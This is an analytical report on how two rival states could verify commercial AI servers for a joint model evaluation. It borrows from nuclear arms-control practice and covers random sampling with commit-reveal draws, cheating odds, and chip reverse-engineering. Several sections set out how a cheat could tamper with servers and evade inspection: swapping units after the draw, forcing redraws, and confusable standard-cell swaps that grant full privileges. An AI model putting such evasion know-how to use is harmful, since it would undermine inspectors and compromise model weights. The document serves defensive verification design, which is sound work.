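The instrument with green and red lights that inspectors used in Norway in 2009 was an early version of the UK–Norway information barrier, a device that takes a secret measurement and releases only an agreed, harmless answer. That exercise was the technology's first field test, according to the UK-Norway Initiative (2010). Work had begun in 2007, and according to Hoibraten (2011) the partners built two prototypes to one agreed design, one in each country. The UK government said that using cobalt-60 instead of plutonium let the participants discuss every technical problem freely.

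After 2010 the partners moved on to real plutonium. The new version checked whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold, without revealing the ratio. It ran on batteries, and its electronics were built from standard commercial components.

The team wrote the software twice, once in Ada and once in assembly code, to learn whether one version was easier to authenticate. Both versions did the same mathematics. Assembly code is close to machine instructions and needs only a simple program to translate it. Ada is a high-level language that people can read more easily, but they then have to trust the more complicated compiler that turns it into machine instructions.

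In autumn 2012 the team tested the instrument on plutonium samples at Dounreay, a nuclear site in Scotland, while inspectors from Euratom, the European nuclear agency, were present. The samples weighed hundreds of grams each and covered a range of ratios. The team then changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and in 2014 tried it on internationally recognised standard samples. The results helped to estimate how often the instrument would give a wrong answer in a laboratory. In 2015 Norway and the United Kingdom still described it as a research tool that would be challenging to use in a real inspection.

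Britain and the United States started a similar project in 2013, after they had trouble authenticating equipment in their 2011 exercise. According to the National Nuclear Security Administration (2017), they wanted a doorway detector that could find small quantities of fissile material, and a tested procedure that would satisfy both host and monitor. *A Modular Approach to Trusted System Design for Arms Control Treaty Verification* (Polack, Brubaker and colleagues, 2020) describes the finished device, which has separate modules for power, detection and alarms, each in its own tamper-indicating enclosure. The designers used circuit boards with only two layers to make them easier to inspect by eye and by X-ray.

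According to the National Nuclear Security Administration, the advantage of joint design is that neither party ever has to authenticate or certify an unfamiliar system. Both know what every part is for, and they can build in features that serve both authentication and certification from the beginning. But the process was slow for the UK–Norway project, which was still a research effort after eight years, with an instrument that answered one yes-or-no question.

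An AI accelerator would be much harder to design jointly. Few companies in the world can design a chip like the H200, which contains about 80 billion transistors. Two rivals would have to share the knowledge that American export controls exist to withhold, and their chip would probably be obsolete before they finished checking it. Brotz, Hymel and colleagues (2016), in *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems*, identified processors as the parts of treaty equipment likely to be hardest to verify, and compared the options on cost and surplus functions. A radiation detector can run on a modest chip chosen for simplicity, but a leading AI model cannot. Joint design suits smaller equipment around the server, such as an enclosure or a device that records network traffic.

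### Commercial stock, or parts from each side

Ordinary commercial servers already exist, and the vendor built them for customers who have nothing to do with the evaluation. However, they include features that those customers wanted and the evaluation doesn't need. Polack and colleagues note that commercial radiation detectors might have been acceptable twenty years earlier, but that many now have wireless links and smartphone connections. They also found that trust is hard to establish in systems with a lot of embedded software, and harder when the code is proprietary. Commercial AI servers have both unneeded features and a lot of proprietary embedded software. Custom equipment avoids these problems, but its builder knows exactly who will use it and for what. At a 2007 workshop, British and American specialists concluded that the choice between commercial and custom technology, which had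 divided the field, was much less clear-cut than people had thought.

A third possibility is for each party to supply some of the parts and for both to assemble the machine together. Polack and colleagues describe a chain of modules in which the two parties supply alternate links. Each party then controls what goes into the other's modules and sees what comes out. Data flows in only one direction, so a module near the end of the chain cannot send a trigger back to one near the beginning. *An Architectural Approach to Authentication and Certification of Arms Control Equipment* (Benz and Tolk, 2018) proposes a related architecture in which one party can trust a module that the other provides, even if the module is programmable.

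This works less well inside a server, where data moves constantly in both directions between processors, accelerators and memory. Many network cards can also read and write the server's memory directly, so the evaluator and the model owner would each worry about a card the other supplied. Parts that do not handle data are easier to divide between the parties. One could supply the power cables and the other the racks, and each side's examiners could open a few of the other's parts.

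For an evaluation in the next few years, the practical choice is commercial servers ordered with as few optional parts as possible. The remaining danger is that the vendor may know which servers are going to the evaluation.

### Blind buys

In a blind buy, the purchaser conceals who will use the goods, so that an adversary cannot pick out the units meant for that user and alter them. Tolk recommended buying all hardware and software, including compilers, this way where possible. He also advised buying enough security-critical chips at the start to last the whole inspection regime, preferably from a single production lot, so that inspectors would have less variation to deal with.

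This is good advice for a small processor that shops sell by the thousand, but AI servers can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and vendors often allocate scarce models to customers they know. A cloud company could order a few dozen without attracting attention, but an unknown firm ordering the same number would be questioned. Buying everything at once, as Tolk advises, makes the order larger and easier to notice. Support contracts, delivery addresses and later requests for spare parts can also reveal the user. So can attestation, if checking a chip's certificate means contacting the vendor online, so the parties should download the certificates for a large range of chips beforehand.

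A blind buy by the evaluator's agents may keep the vendor from knowing where the servers are going, but it also gives the evaluator sole control of them. Under Brotz's sole-control rule, the model owner must then treat them as the evaluator's equipment. A purchase through a front company can reassure both sides only if both have people with the servers from the moment the vendor hands them over.

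The parties could instead be open about who is buying and hide which units they will take. They could tell the vendor that they will take servers from stock it has already built and packed, and name the warehouse and date at the last moment. The vendor would then have little time to prepare special machines, and if the parties drew servers at random, it would not know which ones they would use. Neither method protects against a vendor that alters everything it makes.

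### What the vendor's government can do

A vendor may have strong commercial reasons to refuse to tamper with its products, since it would lose customers around the world if it were caught, but its government may force it to. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges organisations to support state intelligence work. In 2016 an American court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way in, so the courts never finally settled whether the government could compel a company to do this.

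The Apple case is relevant because phones and servers both check the vendor's signature before they accept new firmware. Whoever controls the signing key can make altered firmware that the hardware treats as genuine. The reference hashes help detect this, since altered firmware would have a valid signature but the wrong hash. They are little help if the vendor altered the firmware before both parties recorded the hashes.

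Export law affects the purchase even when the vendor is honest. In January 2026 the US Commerce Department began to consider exports of H200-class chips to China case by case, on conditions that included testing by an independent laboratory in the United States before shipment. Bessent's remark about the H200 that November suggests that these were still the most advanced chips the US would allow. If the guarded site is in China, the evaluation may therefore have to run on H200s, even if the model's owner normally uses newer chips. The laboratory test would also put the chips in American custody shortly before delivery, so either Chinese escorts would need to be present or the test would have to come before the random draw.

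Putting the site in the United States does not avoid the problem, because Chinese examiners will want to take sample servers home and dismantle them, and those samples are exports as well. American rules can also apply to chips after they reach a third country. The rules cover technical data too, and giving controlled data to a foreign national can count as an export even inside the United States, so some of the documents supporting the parts list might need a licence.

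Export licensing conflicts with the blind buy, because an exporter normally has to tell the government who will use the goods. To deal with this, the two states could settle the licences in the evaluation agreement, before they approach a vendor. The licences would need to cover the operating units, examination units, spares and technical documents, because permission for the operating units alone would leave the Chinese side with no units to take apart.

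## Drawing servers at random from the vendor's stock

Once the two states have a parts list, reference hashes and export licences, they can send inspectors to the vendor's warehouse. A thorough inspection destroys a server, so the states have to judge the servers they will use by inspecting a random sample of similar ones.

### The Los Alamos procedure and its limits

In 2010 MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues, in *Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, described the method in four steps:

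1. The host presents several identical copies of an instrument or component.
2. The monitoring party picks one or more at random to use in the measurement.
3. It picks one or more others at random to examine later in its own facility.
4. Because the copies are identical, whatever the examination shows about one copy holds for the other.

In 2012, MacArthur and colleagues added that after the draw, the two parties test the chosen instrument together in the host's building before using it, and store any leftover copies as spares under both parties' seals.

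The method gives the monitoring party more time and better access. In the host's building, inspectors may get a short, escorted look at an instrument, and none at all after it has measured a warhead. In their own laboratory they can take a copy apart, and the Los Alamos group thought that, with enough time and access, its hardware and software could be completely reverse-engineered. But MacArthur and colleagues warned that random selection "does not 'solve' the authentication problem", though people often treat it as a panacea. It changes when and where the monitoring party examines a copy, but the party still has to recognise any alteration.

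Moving the examination also makes custody harder. The result is evidence about the operating copy only if neither copy has changed since the draw. In the 2012 procedure, the host keeps custody of the operating copy from certification until use. The monitoring party keeps custody of the operating copy from the draw until use, and of the examination copy until it reaches the laboratory. A cheat could exploit a gap in the monitoring party's custody of either copy, by altering the operating copy after the draw or by replacing an altered examination copy with a sound one on the way to the laboratory.

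MacArthur and colleagues assumed that both governments were "officially and unofficially committed" to their agreement. Two rivals testing each other's AI models can't assume this, and the MacArthur paper does not cover Cankaya's worst case, in which each side secretly tries to cheat.

Britain and Norway tried random selection on a small scale in their December 2010 exercise. The hosts insisted on supplying and handling the inspection equipment, but they let the inspectors choose seals at random and check them once in place. The UK–Norway Initiative's conference presentation *The United Kingdom* (2012) reports that this partly made up for the host's control of the equipment, though the teams found it awkward for one side to place a seal and the other to check it. Seals are much smaller and cheaper than servers, which can weigh more than 100 kilograms with eight accelerators, and nobody in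 the exercise was trying to cheat. Two years later MacArthur and colleagues still thought that the practicalities of random selection were not well understood.

Work on AI is no further along. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes an auditing scheme whose highest level of assurance includes destructive tests on samples of hardware. Brundage and colleagues, who designed the scheme, call that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

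### The same steps with servers

Los Alamos let the monitoring party draw alone. The host had no reason to object, because it had certified every copy and would accept any of them. With a vendor's servers, neither party can certify the whole lot, and each suspects that the other knows which units have been altered. A party that drew alone could put an altered server straight into service, so both have to take part in the draw. For a lot of 40 servers, the procedure might go like this:

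1. The vendor gives both parties the serial numbers of all the matching servers in its warehouses, before they name a warehouse or a date.
2. Both parties' inspectors arrive together, close off an area of the warehouse and bring 40 of the listed servers into it.
3. They compare each server with the parts list, read its firmware hashes and settle which units to exclude.
4. Each party fixes its own tag and seal to every server, and both sign a numbered list.
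5. The parties carry out a joint random draw.
6. They divide the lot into eight operating units, eight examination units and 24 sealed spares.
7. The examination units leave for the laboratory. The rest stay under both parties' seals until the examiners report.

The operating units will run the evaluation. The examiners take apart the examination units, which never go into service. The sealed spares replace operating units that fail.

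The tags need a pattern that is hard to copy, or a cheat could put a duplicate on a substitute server. One candidate is the reflective particle tag, which British and American specialists have studied since 2006, according to the National Nuclear Security Administration. It works on the same principle as the glitter seals in Norway.

The examination has to finish before the model owner loads its weights. Tolk pointed out that inspectors can use random selection at any stage, but only until the equipment has measured something sensitive. A server that has held the weights will not leave the model owner's sight, so the evaluator cannot open it later.

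The parties should write down formal procedures that make each side's role in the selection clear, as an American working group that included Kouzes, Bratcher and colleagues recommended in *Authentication Procedures* (2001). The group also thought the monitoring party could deter cheating by keeping some of its methods for checking equipment secret from the host. The two states can therefore agree openly on how to draw the servers while each keeps secret how its laboratory will examine them.

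### A draw neither side can steer

If the parties draw numbered balls from a bag, one of them has to supply the bag, and a computer that generates random numbers raises the same difficulty. They can avoid trusting each other's equipment if each contributes a secret number and commits to it before seeing the other's. Cryptographers have known how to do this since 1981, when Manuel Blum showed how two people could fairly toss a coin over the telephone. For the servers, it would work as follows:

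1. Both parties sign the final numbered list of tagged servers.
2. Each party privately generates a long random number, on its own equipment or by rolling dice.
3. Each computes the hash of its number and gives the hash to the other in writing. The hash does not reveal the number, but the party cannot later find a different number that matches it.
4. Once both have exchanged hashes, each reveals its number, and the other checks it against the hash.
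5. They add the two numbers and feed the sum into a shuffling formula agreed in advance. The servers in the first eight places become operating units, the next eight become examination units, and the rest become spares.

A smaller case shows why this is fair. Suppose the parties want to pick one server from 40, numbered 0 to 39. Each chooses a number, and they add the two, divide by 40 and take the remainder. If one chose 17 and the other 31, the sum is 48 and the remainder is 8, so they pick server 8. To steer the choice there, the party that chose 17 would have had to know that the other would choose 31. As long as one party chooses at random and keeps its number secret, all 40 results are equally likely whatever the other does, so each party needs to trust only its own random choice.

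The actual numbers would have to be much longer, perhaps 77 digits, because a party could otherwise hash every possible number until it found the match. Each party should also include its own name in what it hashes, so that neither can copy the other's hash and present it as its own.

At the fourth step, whichever party reveals second can still work out the result before revealing its number, and refuse to go on if it dislikes the result. In the worked example below, a cheat with three altered servers would raise its chance of success from about 30 per cent to about 51 per cent if it could force one redraw. To prevent this, each party can also put its number in a sealed envelope that both sides watch until the reveal. If one party refuses to reveal, the other opens its envelope. If the number inside does not match the hash, the parties should reject the whole lot and treat the mismatch as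 a breach.

### Who may exclude a unit

Inspectors will want to exclude some servers, such as one with a crushed crate or a power supply that isn't on the list. But if exclusions were allowed after the draw, a party whose altered server was picked for examination could point to a dent and ask for a replacement. All exclusions therefore have to be final before either party reveals its number.

Excluding servers before the draw can also help a cheat, though less. Suppose eight of 40 servers will go into service, one of the 40 is altered, and the cheat finds excuses to remove ten sound ones before the draw. The altered server's chance of going into service then rises from 8 in 40 (20 per cent) to 8 in 30 (27 per cent).

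The parties could let either side exclude any server without giving a reason, but send every excluded server to the examiners along with the eight drawn. A server chosen at random from the listed stock would replace it in the lot. A cheat could then not use an exclusion to keep an altered server from being examined, and a suspicious party could have any server it doubted opened. Kouzes and colleagues also allowed the monitoring party to choose particular components for examination elsewhere. The agreement should cap the number of exclusions, because either side could otherwise run up a large bill for the other.

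### Whole servers or modules

MacArthur and colleagues favoured drawing modules instead of whole instruments. Their example was a neutron detector made of six separate slabs, any of which the monitoring party could take home. Modules are easier to ship, and duplicates cost less. The Los Alamos group thought size had replaced complexity as the main concern, because examiners can study a complicated item in their own laboratory if it is small enough to be taken there. But they warned that inspectors could lose track of very small items.

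For the price of one AI server, the parties could draw dozens of network cards and memory modules, so they could open far more of these than whole servers. But inspecting these modules would not reveal an alteration on the main board, and somebody would have to assemble the operating servers afterwards while both sides watched every step. Kouzes and colleagues noted that parts that work correctly on their own may not do so once connected. A cheat could exploit this by splitting an alteration between two modules so that neither looks suspicious by itself.

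*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that inspectors may need to check a few chips, picked at random after manufacture, against the intended design. These checks would provide useful evidence about the chips but would not show what happened to them between the factory and the warehouse.

For a jointly held evaluation, it is safer to draw whole servers and let the examiners divide their effort among the modules. A draw of eight servers with eight accelerators each yields 64 accelerators, which may be more than a laboratory can examine in full. If the cheat altered one accelerator in a server and the examiners fully open only one of the eight, they have a one-in-eight chance of opening the altered one.

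### How much a sample of eight can find

Suppose an adversary has altered *d* of the 40 servers, and examiners detect every altered server they open. The adversary succeeds if no altered server goes to the examiners and at least one goes into service.

Write C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. The *d* altered servers can fall into the 40 places in C(40, *d*) equally likely ways. In C(32, *d*) of these they all miss the eight examination places. In C(24, *d*) of them they miss the eight operating places as well, and all end up among the spares. The adversary's chance of success is therefore

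[C(32, *d*) − C(24, *d*)] / C(40, *d*).

| Altered servers in the lot | Examiners find at least one | At least one operates and examiners find none | All end up among the spares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 36% | 28% | 35% |
| 3 | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| 4 | 61% | 28% | 12% |

Altering more than three servers leaves the cheater worse off, because the added risk that the examiners will find one outweighs the added chance that one will enter service.

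A cheater that fears exposure would do best to alter only one server. It would then be as likely to succeed as to be caught, so it should not cheat if exposure would hurt it more than success would help. If it altered three, it would be considerably more likely to be caught than to succeed.

Examining 16 servers instead of eight, with 16 spares, still leaves a 20 per cent chance of success for a single altered server, because eight of the 40 servers go into service however many are examined. But the larger sample doubles the chance of catching that server to 40 per cent, so cheating stops being worthwhile if the loss from exposure would exceed half the gain from success. It also prevents a cheat from improving its odds by altering more servers, since altering two still gives a 20 per cent chance of success and altering three gives 15 per cent.

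These figures optimistically assume that examiners never miss an alteration. If they have only a 50 per cent chance of finding the alteration in each altered server they open, the cheat's best chance rises to about 43 per cent, which comes from altering five servers.

A state relying on the results must also examine all eight units itself. If the two states take four each and neither trusts the other's laboratory, each relies on a sample of four. The other side's best chance is then about 42 per cent, even if the examiners are perfect. To get the odds in the table, each state needs eight units of its own, which leaves 16 spares.

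### Reducing the chance of success

Drawing from a larger lot lowers the 20 per cent floor. With eight operating units, a single altered server has a 10 per cent chance of going into service from a lot of 80 and a 2 per cent chance from a lot of 400. The parties can get the same 2 per cent chance without buying 400 servers by drawing the lot of 40 at random from a warehouse of 400.

But a cheat can respond to a larger lot by altering more servers. Let *x* be the chance that none of the altered servers goes to the eight examination places. In a very large lot, the chance that none goes to the eight operating places is also about *x*. The cheat succeeds if no altered server is examined and at least one is put into operation, which has a chance of about *x*(1 − *x*). This peaks at 25 per cent, when *x* is one half. In a stock of 400, the cheat would have to alter more than 30 servers to reach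 that figure, and would have about an even chance of being exposed. Altering so many would also take more people, any of whom might talk, and most of the altered servers would go to other customers, who might notice something wrong.

To bring a tamperer's best chance of getting an altered server into use undetected well below 25 per cent, the parties have to examine more servers than they use. In a large lot, examining twice as many as they use reduces that chance to about 15 per cent, and examining four times as many reduces it to about 8 per cent. If a server costs $300,000, a sample of 16 would cost $4.8 million and a sample of 32 would cost $9.6 million. Kouzes and colleagues expected the cost of authentication to rise faster than the confidence it brings, and expected that confidence never to reach certainty.

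The parties can also have the evaluator run every question on two operating servers and compare the answers, so that a single altered server can't falsify a result without causing a mismatch. A cheat then needs at least two altered servers in service. In the lot of 40 with eight perfectly examined units, the cheat's best chance of that is about 11 per cent. Reaching it requires altering five or six servers, which gives the examiners at least a 69 per cent chance of finding one. The comparison works only if two unaltered servers give the same answer to the same question. AI models don't always do this, though Baker and colleagues outline ways to control the variation.

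Comparing answers does not stop a leak. If every server holds a complete copy of the weights, one altered server can leak the whole model. The model owner can reduce the damage by splitting the weights across several servers. A very large model may need several servers anyway, but splitting a model small enough to fit on one would slow the evaluation down.

### Ways round the draw

All these calculations assume that the lot is an ordinary sample of the vendor's stock and that each server stays in the group the draw put it in. A cheat may find it easier to break one of those assumptions than to get past the draw by luck.

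If the vendor sets aside 40 servers for the inspectors before they arrive, it can alter as many as it likes, and under the rule in Brotz the whole lot counts as supplied by the vendor's state. Giving short notice and drawing from a larger stock built for ordinary customers make this tampering harder, but neither helps if the vendor alters every server it makes.

**Late additions to stock.** A vendor that hears about the visit could add newly altered servers to the warehouse, or claim to have just sold the servers that the inspectors ask for. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a remedy for a similar problem in checking national stocks of AI chips. Inspectors would name a random sample by serial number, and each facility would have to hold its chips for a minimum period between receiving and shipping them, so that it could not always claim that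 the requested chips had just left. The idea comes from the International Atomic Energy Agency's "mailbox declarations", in which nuclear plants file records in advance and keep items on site long enough for inspectors to check them. A vendor could likewise agree that a server must have been on the list for 30 days before it can enter the lot, and that no listed server may leave the warehouse between the announcement of the visit and the draw. However, the scheme for national stocks aims to catch large numbers of altered chips, and a sample that reliably catches those may easily miss a single altered server.

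**Swaps between the draw and the sealing.** Once the parties reveal their numbers, everybody in the room knows which servers will operate. If a cheat has altered one server, there is a 60 per cent chance that it is among the spares, and the cheat could then swap it for an operating unit while nobody is looking. If the swap always worked, the cheat's overall chance of success would rise from 20 to 80 per cent. The parties can prevent it by sealing all 40 servers before the draw, so that the result only changes what they write beside each number on the list. Nobody should move a server until both sides have rechecked the tags and seals. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also has inspectors watch the exits and check whatever leaves a room they have not yet inspected. Both parties need enough people to do that for as long as the area stays closed, and the hosts in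 Norway did not always have enough in 2009.

The examiners never open the spares, so each spare that goes into service raises the chance that an altered server will run the model. If four of the eight operating servers fail and spares replace them, 12 of the original 40 servers will have run the model, and a single altered server's chance of being one of them rises from 20 to 30 per cent. Each time they need a replacement, the parties could draw two spares, examine one and install the other if the examiners find nothing. Kouzes and colleagues recommend authenticating stored equipment again if its protection has lapsed, so a spare with a damaged seal should go to the examiners and not into service.

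After the evaluation, the parties could open all the unused spares. If a cheat had altered two servers, this would cut its chance of escaping detection from about 64 per cent to under 4 per cent, because it would escape only if both had gone into service. Opening the spares would not catch a cheat that altered only one server and got it into service. A late discovery would still help the evaluator, which could discard the score and rerun the test, but the model owner would learn only that its weights may already have been stolen.

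## Taking apart the examination units

After the draw, each state takes its eight examination units to its own laboratory. The laboratories will probably belong to government agencies or defence contractors, because taking modern chips apart requires specialists and equipment worth millions of dollars. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) note in *SoK*, a survey of 187 papers on reverse-engineering hardware, that these costs largely confine the work to national security and supply-chain checks.

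### Separate laboratories and secret methods

Each state keeps its examination methods secret, because a cheat that knew the examiners never opened memory modules would hide its alteration in one.

No examination unit goes back into service, even one that the examiners have only photographed. A state has sole control of any server in its own laboratory, so under Brotz's rule the other state would have to treat a returned server as its rival's equipment. The examiners can also cut or dissolve any part of a unit, since it will not be returned.

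When a laboratory reports an alteration, secrecy may lead the other state to suspect that the laboratory planted it. To reduce this suspicion, the two states can open each examination unit together at the warehouse and sign photographs of its boards before it leaves. If an extra component appears in those photographs, the laboratory cannot have added it. The laboratory should also stop cutting as soon as it suspects an alteration, and show the part to the other side's specialists without explaining why it looked there.

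If examiners found an alteration inside a chip, they would have no earlier picture to compare it with. The finding would be reason enough to reject the lot, which loses only money and time, but it would be weak evidence for accusing a government of cheating.

### Boards, parts and firmware

Examiners should start with the quickest and least destructive checks. Before cutting anything, they should also record each unit's weight, power use and start-up behaviour, for comparison with the operating units when those arrive at the site. Few public figures exist for a whole AI server, so these times and costs are mostly rough estimates:

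| Examination | Time | Main equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs and X-rays of every board | Several days per server | X-ray scanner, several hundred thousand dollars |
| Parts and markings | A few days per server | Microscopes and testers, tens of thousands of dollars |
| Firmware read-out | One or two days per server | Soldering tools and chip readers, a few thousand dollars |
| Imaging a small chip of an older generation | Weeks per chip | Electron microscope and preparation tools, up to millions of dollars |
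| Imaging a whole accelerator | Possibly years per chip | Several sets of the same equipment |

**Boards.** Examiners photograph both sides of every board and overlay the pictures on those from other servers, as electronics factories do to catch assembly faults. The comparison shows added or missing components, extra wires and any solder residue left from replacing a chip. X-rays show the joints underneath chips and the copper tracks inside the board. A server's main board may have 20 or more layers of copper, which overlap in an ordinary X-ray. To separate them, examiners can scan the board from many angles, or sand it down and photograph one layer at a time.

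These checks are good at finding the kind of alteration that Bloomberg Businessweek described in 2018, when it claimed that Chinese agents had put chips about the size of a grain of rice on server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro denied the story, as did Apple and Amazon, which the story also named, and nobody has publicly produced an altered board. Board checks will miss a chip that is wrong only inside its case.

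**Parts and markings.** Examiners compare the number on every component with the agreed parts list. Counterfeiters sometimes sand the printing off a chip and add a new number, which a microscope or a solvent may reveal. A better check is to remove the case and look at the silicon, which often carries its maker's marks and has a recognisable layout. In 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis company, opened a Huawei Ascend 910B accelerator and found silicon made by Taiwan's TSMC, although American rules restricted TSMC from supplying Huawei. Inspecting the silicon requires a genuine chip for comparison but no design files. It can expose a substitute chip but cannot detect a small change to a genuine design.

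Examiners remove each memory chip that holds firmware, read it with their own reader, and compare hashes of the contents with the agreed values. This is the cheapest strong check available.

Some firmware is harder to reach because it sits inside another chip. Manufacturers often build a processor's first start-up program permanently into the silicon. Baker and colleagues point out that in a secure start-up the firmware itself supplies the evidence that it is genuine, so malicious firmware could hide its presence. They suggest stripping down the chip and scanning the memory that holds the firmware, preferably only the part with the first start-up program.

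Servers also contain programmable logic chips, whose circuits depend on a configuration file. Examiners can check that file by its hash too. If the hash doesn't match, they may struggle to find out what the altered file does. Karadağ and colleagues found that published methods for decoding these files concentrate on one vendor, AMD, and often rely on design software that AMD abandoned in 2013. The parties can reject the lot without decoding the file, but they would need to decode it to prove malice.

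### Opening a chip

To recover a chip's full circuit, according to Karadağ and colleagues, examiners generally work as follows:

1. They dissolve the chip's plastic package with acid, or mill off its metal lid.
2. They often cut one sample in half to learn how thick each layer is and what it is made of.
3. They strip the remaining samples one layer at a time, by etching, polishing or bombarding them with ions, and photograph each layer with a scanning electron microscope.
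4. They stitch the pictures into a map of each layer and line the maps up on top of one another.
5. Software identifies the wires and transistors and works out the circuit they form.

An error in the third step can destroy a layer, and a speck of dust can hide part of the circuit. Karadağ and colleagues conclude that a perfect result requires several samples of the same chip. They also expect people will always have to correct some of the software's mistakes.

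Examiners who have the design files can check a chip without tracing every wire. They grind it from the back down to its lowest layers and take pictures of the standard cells there. These are ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical operation and make up most of a chip's digital circuits. Software then compares each cell in the pictures with the cell that the design file lists at that position. This method will miss a change made only to the wiring higher up.

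### How many changes researchers found

The main public test of this shortcut is *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues, which Ruhr University Bochum describes in *Detecting manipulations in microchips*. The team had four chips that one member had designed earlier, from the 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometre generations (smaller numbers are newer). Nobody could alter the finished chips, so the designer secretly changed the design files instead. His colleagues looked for mismatches between the files and the chips without knowing what he had changed or where.

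The team found 37 of the 40 changes. The three it missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip. It raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells. Puschner said the results gave cause for "cautious optimism", and the team hoped that cleaner rooms, better microscopes and machine learning would catch the changes it had missed.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) applied a new method to the same pictures. (A hardware Trojan is a malicious change hidden in a circuit.) The results below cover the 24 changes in which one standard cell replaced another. The 2023 team had found all 16 other changes.

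| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The new method looks only at vias, the small metal plugs that connect one layer of a chip to the next. For each type of cell, the team lined up 50 pictures and kept the vias that appeared in most of them, which removed dust and noise. The software flags a cell if its vias match another type's pattern better than the pattern for the type named in the design file. It did badly on the 65-nanometre chip because it counted bright specks in the pictures as vias. For the 28-nanometre chip, the analysis took about a day on a laptop and two to four hours of manual review, not counting the time to prepare and photograph the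 chip.

### Changes that look the same

The 2026 method found all 24 swapped cells, but the 2023 team had not chosen those swaps for close resemblance. Dorschel and colleagues also asked what a cheat could do by choosing cells carefully. They compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, and scored each pair by the share of vias that matched. A score of 1 means the two patterns are identical.

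The 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with a score of 1, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one each. The 65-nanometre chip had none, though its closest pairs scored 0.97. Most of the closest pairs on the 90- and 28-nanometre chips were a cell and its logical opposite. For example, an XOR cell outputs 1 when its two inputs differ and an XNOR cell outputs 1 when they are the same, so swapping one for the other inverts the output without changing the wiring.

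To show what such swaps could do, the team altered the design of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Three swaps in a 65-nanometre version, or two in a 28-nanometre version, were enough to give every program the highest privileges. On an AI server, a comparable change to a processor that controls access to memory could let an ordinary program read the model's weights. The team relied on simulations and existing pictures of the same cells, and did not manufacture the altered processors.

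These results suggest that better microscopes would not solve the problem. Averaging 50 pictures had already removed most of the noise, and some pairs still looked the same. The average similarity between cells was also higher on the 28-nanometre chip (0.5) than on the three older chips (0.35 to 0.37). Dorschel and colleagues expect newer generations to be worse, but they tested only one 28-nanometre chip.

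Besides vias, examiners could check dopants, the small amounts of other elements that chipmakers add to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. In 2013 researchers showed that a cheat could alter a circuit by changing only the dopants, leaving the shapes of the transistors and wires intact. The next year another group showed that an electron microscope could detect such changes with the right technique. The same kind of imaging might distinguish some of the identical-looking cells, but Dorschel and colleagues expect it to be expensive and difficult across a whole chip.

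A chip designer can avoid the problem by leaving out the confusable cells. When Dorschel and colleagues tried this on their 28-nanometre processor, its area, delay and power use each rose by less than 0.05 per cent. But this has to happen before the factory makes the chip, so it cannot help two states that buy accelerators already in stock.

### Why the results do not carry over to new accelerators

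TSMC makes the H200 in a process several generations newer than 28 nanometres, using transistors with a raised fin, a design the industry adopted around 2012. Karadağ and colleagues found only four papers on chips with these transistors and none on the design that began to replace them around 2022. Another 39 papers on opening chips did not specify the generation studied. Their searches ended in December 2025, and they concluded that researchers cannot properly verify current generations. Government laboratories may be more advanced, but they have little reason to publish their results.

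Even with good images, the number of transistors makes a chip hard to check. The 2023 team raised about one false alarm for every 3,000 cells. If half of an H200's 80 billion transistors belong to standard cells of ten transistors each, the chip has four billion cells, and the same rate would produce about 1.3 million false alarms. An analyst who spent one minute on each would need about 11 working years to check one chip.

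A harmful circuit can also be very small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal for security blocks that could each check a licence and shut off part of a chip, and each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors. A hidden circuit of that size would account for one in every two million transistors on an H200.

The findings are more relevant to the rest of the server. Management controllers, for example, have often been made at around 40 or 28 nanometres, which the two studies covered, and they are among the most attractive targets. An examination team with limited time would do better to image several of these small chips thoroughly than a small part of one accelerator.

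### Who has the design files

Puschner's team could compare chips with their designs because one of its members had designed the chips. A state examining an H200 would need the design files from Nvidia, and they are among the company's most valuable secrets. Some of the detail belongs to TSMC, whose cell designs customers normally receive under confidentiality agreements. Dorschel and colleagues showed that examiners can build their own patterns for the cells from pictures, but examiners still need a file listing which cell belongs in each place.

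The two states would probably not have equal access. The United States could ask Nvidia for the files or try to force it to hand them over, while China would get them only if both the company and the American government agreed. China has more reason to distrust an American chip but would be less able to check it. The positions would be reversed for Chinese servers.

Nvidia might also object to the examination itself, since the methods that reveal a hidden circuit also reveal the rest of the design. This objection is weak for a chip that Chinese companies can already buy and take apart, but it would be stronger for a newer chip that the US government does not allow China to have.

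Examiners without design files could photograph the same region of accelerators from several servers, and of others bought years earlier through unrelated dealers, and look for differences. But a factory prints a whole production run from one set of masks, the stencils that define a chip's layers, so a change to the masks would appear in every chip of that run, and comparing those chips would not reveal it. To put a different circuit in only one or two accelerators, a cheat would have to pay for separate masks, which cost millions of dollars for a recent generation, and then get those chips into the right servers.

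### Baker and colleagues on checking chips at scale

Baker and colleagues assume that a chip's designer, manufacturer and user may all be working against the inspectors. Their method applies to a random sample of chips:

1. The designer discloses the relevant parts of the design.
2. Examiners strip the sampled chips layer by layer, scan them and check that the layout matches the disclosed one.
3. They check that the layout implements the claimed circuit, with nothing added.
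4. They search the claimed circuit itself for backdoors, for example by mathematical proof or by having specialists attack it.

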